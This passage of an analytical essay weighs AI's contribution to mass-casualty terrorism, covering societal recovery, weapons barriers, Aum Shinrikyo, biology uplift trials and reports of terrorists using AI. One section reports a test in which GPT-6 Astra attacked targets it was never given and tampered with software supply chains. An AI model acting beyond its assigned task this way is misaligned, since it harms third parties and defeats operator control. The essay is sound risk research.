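The experts' median estimate is about four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 100 times theirs for extinction. If the medians are a fair guide, the experts thought about one in three such catastrophes would cause extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether mass death would lead to extinction. RAND's emphasis on isolated survivors supports the superforecasters' lower estimate, although RAND didn't estimate a probability.

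Both figures cover pathogens from any source, including military programmes and laboratory accidents, so the chance that a terrorist group causes extinction this way should be lower.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July. This is some reason to distrust any part of their forecasts that assumed slow progress in AI. It is only weak evidence about who is right on extinction, since a person can misjudge how fast technology improves and still be right about how hard it is to kill everyone.

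### Would the survivors rebuild?

Researchers disagree about whether the survivors of a collapse would ever recover. The main disputes are over how many survivors there would be, what they would know, and what resources they would find.

The optimists include Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord points out that people in several parts of the world developed farming and cities independently, which suggests that civilization doesn't depend on one lucky accident. Survivors would also inherit things the first farmers lacked, such as domesticated crops and animals, libraries, and metal already mined and refined. Even where the details were lost, they would know that engines, vaccines and electricity are possible.

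But knowledge can disappear when too few people practise it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that after rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, its few thousand inhabitants gradually lost some complex skills, including making bone tools. Other researchers dispute this and think the Tasmanians may have stopped needing the tools. Reading about a skill is also different from having it. A manual on making steel would be of limited use to a few hundred people who spent every day finding food, and the paper might rot before their descendants had time to read it.

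Pessimists mainly argue that survivors would lack the *resources* to rebuild. In 1964 the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that a species gets only one chance at advanced technology, because it uses up the accessible coal, oil and high-grade ores along the way. He was probably wrong about metals, since a ruined city contains plenty of steel and copper. Fuel is a harder problem, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once and coal powered much of it. MacAskill thinks enough accessible coal remains for now, but that burning it makes a second industrialization less likely. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilization, thinks survivors could use charcoal, water power and wind instead, though with more difficulty and probably on a smaller scale.

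*Population* matters most when very few people are left. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 80 million people survived, the population would return to 8 billion in about 460 years at 1 per cent annual growth, or in about 4,600 years at 0.1 per cent, which is closer to the pre-industrial rate. If only 800,000 survived, recovery would take twice as long. Even the longest of these times, about 9,200 years, is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

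The evidence that survivors would return to farming and cities is much stronger than the evidence that they would industrialize again, because people have developed farming and cities several times but industrialized only once. Even a slow recovery would end the stagnation, so anyone who argues that a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would defeat every attempt to rebuild for as long as people exist. Expensive energy might, if no substitute for coal ever proved good enough. A lack of instructions seems a weaker explanation, because people first industrialized without any.

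### When an attempt at extinction fails

If an omnicidal group killed 99.99 per cent of people, the 800,000 survivors would probably be scattered across many places, with few doctors or engineers in any of them. They would have to learn to farm before the stored food ran out, perhaps while the same disease was still spreading. According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers warned that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to natural catastrophes. A drought or an epidemic that a large country could survive might kill everyone in a settlement of 500 people.

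Several such losses could cause extinction even though the original attempt failed. If they only kept setting the survivors back, humanity might stay near subsistence for thousands of years. A society that recovered and rebuilt its laboratories would also regain the ability to make the weapon that had destroyed its predecessor, and might collapse again.

A failed attempt could also lead to stagnation, even if it killed relatively few people. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider a government that responds to a terrible attack by constantly watching everyone. It might do so out of real concern for safety, and later rulers might use the system to keep themselves in power. Or politicians who already wanted such power might use the attack as an excuse. The Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933 in this way, although the fire killed nobody.

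After an attempt to kill all of humanity, every government might adopt the same surveillance at about the same time, and each could truthfully cite the attack to justify it. That alone wouldn't make any regime permanent, since the new rulers would still have to deal with rivals, successors and disobedient officials. Foreign armies ended the Nazi regime, but fewer free countries would remain to oppose these new ones. People who had lived through the attack might also be slow to demand an end to the surveillance.

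## Why have the means of mass destruction been scarce?

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb using his idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

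Szilard would have tried to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and any of them might have told someone else. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After that, governments could only have tried to confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities, and he calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb.

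Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". The easily made bomb he imagines is far-fetched, since somebody would probably have set one off by accident long before 1933, but he is right that human caution did not make the real bomb hard to build. Physicists learned how much scarce material it needed only after they had started looking, and they couldn't have undone the discovery if the bomb had turned out to be easy to make.

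The scarcity of means has at least five parts:

- materials and equipment
- explicit knowledge, which people can write down
- tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing
- money and trusted labour
- secrecy for as long as the project takes

Information alone would remove some of these barriers and barely affect others.

### Materials and published knowledge

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that any non-state group has ever had one. The main reason is that the material is hard to get. Even someone who had read everything published about enriched uranium would need a large plant to make it, and such plants are hard to hide.

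Biological weapons have no bottleneck like this, because most of the equipment also has ordinary medical and industrial uses. Export controls can still slow a programme down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that these controls force a covert programme to buy from many suppliers. If the purchases don't work together, the programme has to do research it hadn't planned, so restricting equipment also increases the knowledge it needs.

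A lack of explicit knowledge is the easiest barrier for information to remove, and it was never a strong barrier to nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Spies helped, but Bostrom says the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Perfect security would have gained the United States little time against a rival that could build the factories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the theory of nuclear weapon design is now widely available, while the engineering of reliable long-range missiles is still closely guarded.

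It is less clear how much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons was already public. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Google could never supply everything an attacker needed, because some key steps and a great deal of practical know-how were missing. If so, an AI model could add to what a search engine provides, but some of the missing know-how may be impossible to write down.

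### Tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley interprets the history of biological weapons largely as a history of missing know-how. In one of her examples, a Soviet institute in Russia designed a weapon that a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to manufacture. The plant received samples and extensive written protocols, but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, they needed years of further experiments to adapt the process to local conditions, and the result differed from the original design.

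She argues that tacit knowledge is more than a list of laboratory tips that nobody has written down. Some of it consists of habits that people don't notice they have. Some is spread across a team, so that no single member has all of it, and tends to be lost when the team breaks up. The way an organization works can also help its members learn from one another or prevent them from doing so. On this view, instructions from an AI model are still explicit knowledge, however detailed they are, and a novice would have trouble recognizing which ones are wrong.

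The Soviet case is good evidence that even a plant staffed by professionals needed more than documents. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because the plant was trying to manufacture on an industrial scale. A small group would need to make less, but it would also have far fewer people to learn from.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the tacit-knowledge barrier and may create a false sense of security. They think that much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, and that AI models can already provide this information. One of their cases is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive. In 2011 he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then 69 others in a shooting. His bomb shows that a patient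 amateur can sometimes learn enough to succeed. But it was a conventional explosive, and Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest for living organisms, which are sensitive to how people handle them.

Amodei compares a model's help to technical support. A person who can't repair a computer from the manual may manage it with an expert on the phone, and he fears that a model could guide someone in the same way over weeks or months. This is a better argument than the amount of information a model contains, because the user can report a problem and ask again. But the help still depends on the user noticing the problem and describing it correctly. Researchers can test how often that happens by running laboratory trials with novices, but not by studying old weapons programmes.

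Researchers have also long disagreed about "deskilling", the idea that new technology reduces the training a task requires. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of an annual genetic engineering competition in which student teams do work that only experienced laboratory staff could do several years earlier. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have made similar claims about every new biological technology since the 1980s. Both observations can be true, because individual laboratory tasks may have become much easier while a complete weapon still requires many different tasks and people who can fit them together.

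### Money, people and time

State programmes show how much effort a biological weapon could take. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book on past bioweapons programmes, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) finds that results rarely matched the investment. Her figures for five of them are below.

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons, but only exploratory work on engineered pathogens |
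| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

The Soviet Union spent roughly 3,500 times as much as Aum and got weapons that worked. Iraq spent at least eight times as much as Aum and got very little. These results reflect political decisions as well as technical difficulty. The American arsenal, for example, was small partly because President Nixon ended the programme in 1969.

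Even with money, it is hard to recruit people who will help with mass murder and keep quiet about it. In an earlier article, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a programme's success depends on how its work is organized and managed, as well as on expertise. Secrecy makes both worse, because people who aren't allowed to talk freely to each other learn more slowly. A covert group that brings in more skilled people also has more people who could betray it.

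AI can replace some expert labour, but it would do much less to reduce the cost of buildings and equipment. It might also make secrecy easier by reducing trial and error. According to Fox News, the CNAS study of Aum observed that terrorists need time for trial and error, and that this brings risk. Police have fewer chances to notice a shorter project. But asking a company's model for help may leave a record that a visit to a library would not.

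### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group that faced all five barriers. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with its former leaders for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington.

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio. At first he said that he and his followers would avert a coming apocalypse. Later he said that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

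By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Some of its other plans were less practical. Several members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

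The biological programme apparently never harmed anyone. In 1990 the cult tried to attack the Japanese parliament, two US naval bases and an airport, among other targets, and the authorities didn't notice. Further attempts in 1993 also failed. One member fell into a tank of what the cult believed was a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning.

The chemical programme did kill people. Cult members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) counts 20 deaths in total. Thirteen were in Tokyo, where the gas also injured more than 6,000 people, though some later accounts give 14 because another victim died in 2020. The attacks fell far short of the Armageddon the group hoped to bring about. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation,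 15 per cent of the world's population, would have been about 850 million people in 1995, more than 40 million times the number Aum killed.

A lack of *materials* stopped Aum's nuclear plan at an early stage. The group bought land in Australia, where it meant to look for uranium, but never came close to a bomb. The equipment and materials for its chemical programme were much easier to buy. For its biological programme, it avoided some legitimate suppliers, presumably because investigators might have traced a purchase after an attack.

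*Explicit knowledge* is harder to assess. A competent adviser would probably have caught some of the cult's mistakes, so better information might have helped. But its members were educated and had access to scientific literature, and they gave technical problems little attention.

*Tacit knowledge* seems to have mattered more. The head of the biological programme had no practical experience with the kind of organism he was trying to use. Danzig said at the study's launch that biology requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can rely much more on written instructions. This may partly explain why the chemical programme did better.

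Aum Shinrikyo's main problem was a shortage of trusted labour, not money. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, and about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out crimes including the attacks. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the study's conclusion that this made the programmes easier to hide but severely limited the skills available to them. The hierarchy also caused trouble, because Asahara gave power and resources to people with poor judgement, who exaggerated their progress to please him.

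*Secrecy* slowed the cult down even though the police barely investigated it. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Japan also had no law that specifically banned making poison gas.

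Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved one of its biological problems, another would probably have stopped it. Suppose a project has to overcome five independent obstacles and has a one-in-five chance with each. Its chance of overcoming all of them is one in 3,125. Removing one obstacle raises this to one in 625, which is five times better but still poor.

Real obstacles aren't independent, however. Good advice reduces mistakes, which saves money and shortens the time the group has to hide. An AI model could also have eased Aum's choice between skill and secrecy by giving expert advice without anyone new joining the conspiracy. Asahara might even have learned from it that his lieutenants were exaggerating, if he had asked. Removing one barrier could therefore weaken several others, and the improvement might be much more than fivefold, or close to nothing if the group ignored the advice.

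Aum was a single, strange cult, so it is a poor basis for a general rule, and Bleek suspects that future groups may be less inept. However, the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point governed and taxed millions of people, and it still produced only fairly crude chemical weapons. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. But the CNAS team concluded that a failed attempt may be a warning that the same people will try again, because Aum kept going after repeated accidents and had significant failures before or alongside its successes.

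### People who could, but don't want to

People with the skill and access needed to cause mass destruction may also be unusually unlikely to want mass murder. This possible sixth barrier concerns motive, and a would-be attacker can't overcome it with money or better equipment.

The computer scientist Bill Joy made an early version of the argument about individuals in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). In a passage that Amodei quotes, Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually needed large-scale activities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Twenty-six years later, no individual is known to have used any of the three for mass killing.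 Joy's prediction may have been too early, or he may have underestimated the importance of tacit knowledge and secrecy.

Joy warned about ability spreading to more people. Amodei adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality. Someone like that has a lot to lose and would rarely want to kill huge numbers of strangers for no benefit. The "disturbed loner" who does want to kill usually lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI could end this correlation by giving the loner the biologist's ability without the years of training.

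Wider access would add to the danger even if experts were as likely as anyone else to want mass murder. The negative correlation between ability and motive makes this worse, because the people who gained the ability would be more likely, on average, to want mass murder than those who already had it. Amodei doesn't estimate the numbers needed to work out how much worse.

He says the best objection, which he has rarely seen, is that people who want to kill may not use a weapon just because they can. A biological attack might infect the attacker. It doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and it is hard to aim at particular victims. It may also take months of patient work, even with help. Most people who attack strangers choose something simpler, such as a gun or a vehicle.

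Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection". He says that motives can change and that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have spent a lot of time planning attacks. He thinks an attack would probably not happen as soon as many people could carry one out, but that the risk would become serious over a few years and across millions of people.

His reply is persuasive about organized terrorists and less so about loners. Training not only gives people knowledge but also selects those who can work carefully for years, and a model can't give that patience to someone who lacks it. The link between ability and motive may therefore survive in a weaker form, as a link between patience and motive. It would weaken further if AI agents could do the tedious work, since the user would then need less patience.

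### Trained people who did attack

Amodei acknowledges that some capable people do attack, citing Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins as examples. Kaczynski is the weakest test of the three, because his training in mathematics had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. He did evade the FBI for nearly 20 years, and his case mainly shows that intelligence and discipline don't rule out a wish to kill.

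Ivins is a closer fit because he was a specialist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Ivins was solely responsible. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. Some of his former colleagues doubted that he could have done the work unnoticed. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and compensated.

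The dispute over whether Ivins was guilty doesn't much affect Amodei's argument, because even if he was innocent, the real attacker probably had unusual skill or access. But whoever sent them, the letters don't show that a trained specialist wanted mass death. Investigators believed Ivins hoped to revive support for his vaccine research, a goal that mass death would not have served. The letters killed five people, while a gunman with no scientific training killed 49 at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

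The thousands of people who worked on state biological weapons are probably better evidence for the sixth barrier than these few cases are against it. None of the Soviet scientists is known to have carried out a private attack, although many lost their jobs or pay when the Soviet Union collapsed. But they had spent their careers preparing weapons that could kill enormous numbers of strangers, because their government wanted them to. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, but kept working after Germany's defeat. Expertise seems to make people unlikely to commit mass murder on their own, but it offers much less protection when an organization they trust asks for their help.

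Education is no safeguard either. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog studied extremists of several ideologies and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university. Many engineers have the discipline and technical habits that Amodei associates with people who have too much to lose, though they aren't virologists.

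Aum shows how a group can overcome the sixth barrier without finding an expert who already wants to kill. Its early members joined a group devoted to yoga and meditation, and the violence began later and escalated gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and the leaders secretly disposed of the body to avoid attention. They then had a member killed when he tried to leave, and later had a lawyer killed along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave. By the time the cult wanted weapons of mass destruction, its virologist and its doctor were already members.

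## What does AI give a would-be attacker today?

AI gives a would-be attacker a lot of written knowledge, some practical help, and almost no materials or equipment. Novices who used it in a biology laboratory in 2025 did little or no better than novices who had only the internet, although the models have improved since. AI helps more with attacks on computer networks, because it can carry out the steps itself. People have also begun using AI to prepare real attacks. In the best-documented cases, they used ordinary weapons such as bombs, guns and knives, and it is hard to tell whether AI made much difference.

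### Trials with novices

In early 2025, an OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That didn't show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. Testing this requires researchers to give AI to some beginners but not others and compare how they do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic,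 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent) and finished about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

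So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When planning it, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent would finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of a novice's odds of finishing with AI.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made the novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely, though some improvement was more likely under the model. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was about 1.3. A 1.4-fold gain multiplied across three tasks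 would have been nearly threefold, so there is no sign that small gains added up to a large one.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results. Hong and colleagues report that the group expected 12 per cent of the novices to finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. The forecasters overestimated both how many novices would finish without AI and how much AI would help.

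Everyone in the trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock, so the results apply only to explicit and tacit knowledge. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials, keep the work secret, and combine the separate tasks into one project. But the participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could take years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, helped pay for the trial, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over its design.

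AI helped much more with problems people could solve at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written questions and computer exercises from eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts attempted four of the eight sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those.

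The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with just ten people doing all the multiple-choice and short written tasks. But the gain over using only the internet is too large to dismiss. It could have been larger still if many of the novices had copied the model's answers, because the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.

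Both experiments used models from about the same time, so better models can't explain why AI helped a lot with desk work but only a little with laboratory work. The obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires more tacit knowledge. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a beginner what to do with their hands.

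### Wrong advice and better models

But tacit knowledge explains less than it seems to. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. The novices had more trouble with a task that required choosing the right materials from a long list, and the models often gave them wrong answers on it.

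Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by the nonprofit SecureBio with RAND, and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. One of the trial's authors told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

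These conversations support Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a novice has trouble recognizing bad instructions, but they also weaken her conclusion. A novice who fails because the instructions were wrong lacked explicit knowledge, which a more accurate model can supply. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those the participants had used.

So the trial's result is already somewhat out of date, and probably understates how much current models help. We don't know by how much, because nobody seems to have repeated the trial with novices and 2026 models. Earlier laboratory studies don't answer the question either. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a harmless exercise with bacteria. Hong and colleagues note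 that such hands-on studies have been rare, and either short or limited to ten people or fewer.

Practice at using AI might matter as much as the accuracy of its answers. Four in ten of the people with access to AI never showed a model a photograph of their work, and those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them least. People who have since spent a year or more using AI every day may get more out of it.

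An attacker who lacks skill could also have machines do the work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. The person making the request needs much less practical skill. But people still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of the equipment when it failed, and its demonstrations didn't involve living cells or animals. Turner points out that the demonstrations don't show that a novice could use the laboratory for dangerous work. An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, and its owners could check what people ask it to make.

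### What the developers' thresholds mean

The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than saying the models would help. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

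| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Assumed so |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help people to make novel chemical or biological weapons | No, in Anthropic's judgement of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| OpenAI, "High" in biology | Meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Assumed so since July 2025 |
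| OpenAI, "High" in cyber | Remove existing obstacles to attacking computer systems on a large scale | Assumed so since February 2026 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

"Assumed so" means the company applies the stronger safeguards as if the model had reached the threshold. When OpenAI first did this for biology, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's definition also compares the model with the tools people had in 2021, so a new model can meet it even if it adds little to the models people already use.

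Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such help may matter more than help for novices, because a well-resourced group already has much of what AI can't provide, as Aum Shinrikyo did. But the public can't use the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards.

The companies write these thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them. Outside organizations test some models but don't make the decision. A company might play down a danger to release a product sooner, or exaggerate it to seem responsible or ahead of its rivals. Assuming the worst is sensible when missing a real danger could do so much harm, but it makes the thresholds better evidence of what the companies fear than of how much an attacker would gain.

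### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute, one of the main outside testers, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times. This is strong evidence that AI has weakened the explicit-knowledge barrier, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the protocols. In the same article, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that making a dangerous virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

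The institute also tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders watching for intruders, so a well-run company would probably be harder to attack.

In a test the institute reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. According to The Next Web, it completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The test was a simulation, and OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses to block such activity. The results still suggest that someone could give a system like this a limited task and accidentally cause much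 wider damage.

A cyberattack is carried out through text and commands, so a model that can describe how to do one can usually do it too. The user needs no manual skill, and when a command fails, the model can read the error message and try again. AI can therefore replace skilled labour much more completely in a cyberattack than in a laboratory, and the attacker needs hardly any materials.

But breaking into a network doesn't kill anyone by itself, so cyber skills would mostly help with the indirect routes that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, such as interfering with a nuclear-armed state's warning systems. Results from the simulated company network are only weak evidence about those systems, which governments protect much more carefully.

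### Attacks in which people used AI

Researchers have begun to count the real attacks and plots in which people used AI. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counts 12 incidents involving 15 people up to September 2026. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that tracks how terrorists use the internet, had already identified 30 cases by July, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). Both totals depend heavily on how researchers define AI use and terrorism.

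A large share of those deaths came from one attack in November 2025, when a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20. Tech Against Terrorism says the engineer of the group behind the attack used ChatGPT and YouTube to research the bomb.

Even if AI had been essential in all 30 cases, the total would be small. Breivik killed 77 people in one day in 2011 without any AI. In the European Union, terrorists killed six people in 2025, and about half of that year's 45 attacks failed or were foiled, according to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026). So far, there is no sign in European death tolls that AI has made terrorists much more capable.

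Armed groups may be getting more from AI than lone attackers. The researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, she writes that the group has used AI routinely since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics, study its failed attacks and keep its activities secret. A former commander told her that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gave the group accuracy.

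If he is right, AI helps such groups keep their work secret and avoid some casualties, as well as giving them knowledge. Juelich also writes that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used an AI coding tool to write guidance software for a rocket. In that case AI replaced a programmer the group would otherwise have had to find and trust.

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes one of Juelich's stranger cases, in which a faction asked AI how to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. The faction had an explanation of the stunt, but its fighters had to learn most of the skill through practice.

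Juelich calls Boko Haram's use of AI conventional. But some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and she thinks governments should treat this as a warning about chemical and biological weapons. Her evidence depends on what former members remember and chose to tell her, and they may not know what the group would have managed without AI.

### Better than a search engine?

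An attacker who used AI might have found the same information elsewhere. Matthew Livelsberger used ChatGPT before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025. As a serving special forces soldier, he probably knew more about explosives than most people who might ask a chatbot about them. The engineer in the Delhi case used YouTube as well as ChatGPT, and people were building car bombs long before either existed.

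*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article published in May 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI can make propaganda, recruitment, reconnaissance and planning more efficient, but that there is limited evidence that it makes terrorists significantly more capable.

Saving time can still matter, because many people give up on a task when it takes too long. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says there is a stark difference between asking a question and getting all the information at once, and searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. This seems most relevant to loners, since an organized group can assign someone to do the research.

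Tech Against Terrorism put nearly 2,500 questions to 27 AI models and rated whether each answer would help an attacker more than a web search would. It judged that about a third would. Two open-weight models whose safety training had been removed complied 89 and 100 per cent of the time. The nonprofit paid for the test itself and worked independently of the AI companies, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026).

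The test shows that many models will provide information they should withhold. It shows less about uplift, because nobody acted on the answers. The novices in the laboratory trial mostly failed even though their models would answer their questions. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four popular chatbots had produced largely viable plans for hypothetical attacks, but it made no controlled comparison with ordinary internet searches.

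Records of real attacks can't settle the question soon either. If half of all attacks succeeded without AI and 60 per cent succeeded with it, researchers would need almost 400 attacks of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The European Union has about 45 attacks a year in total. Attackers who choose to use AI may also differ from others in ways that affect whether they succeed.

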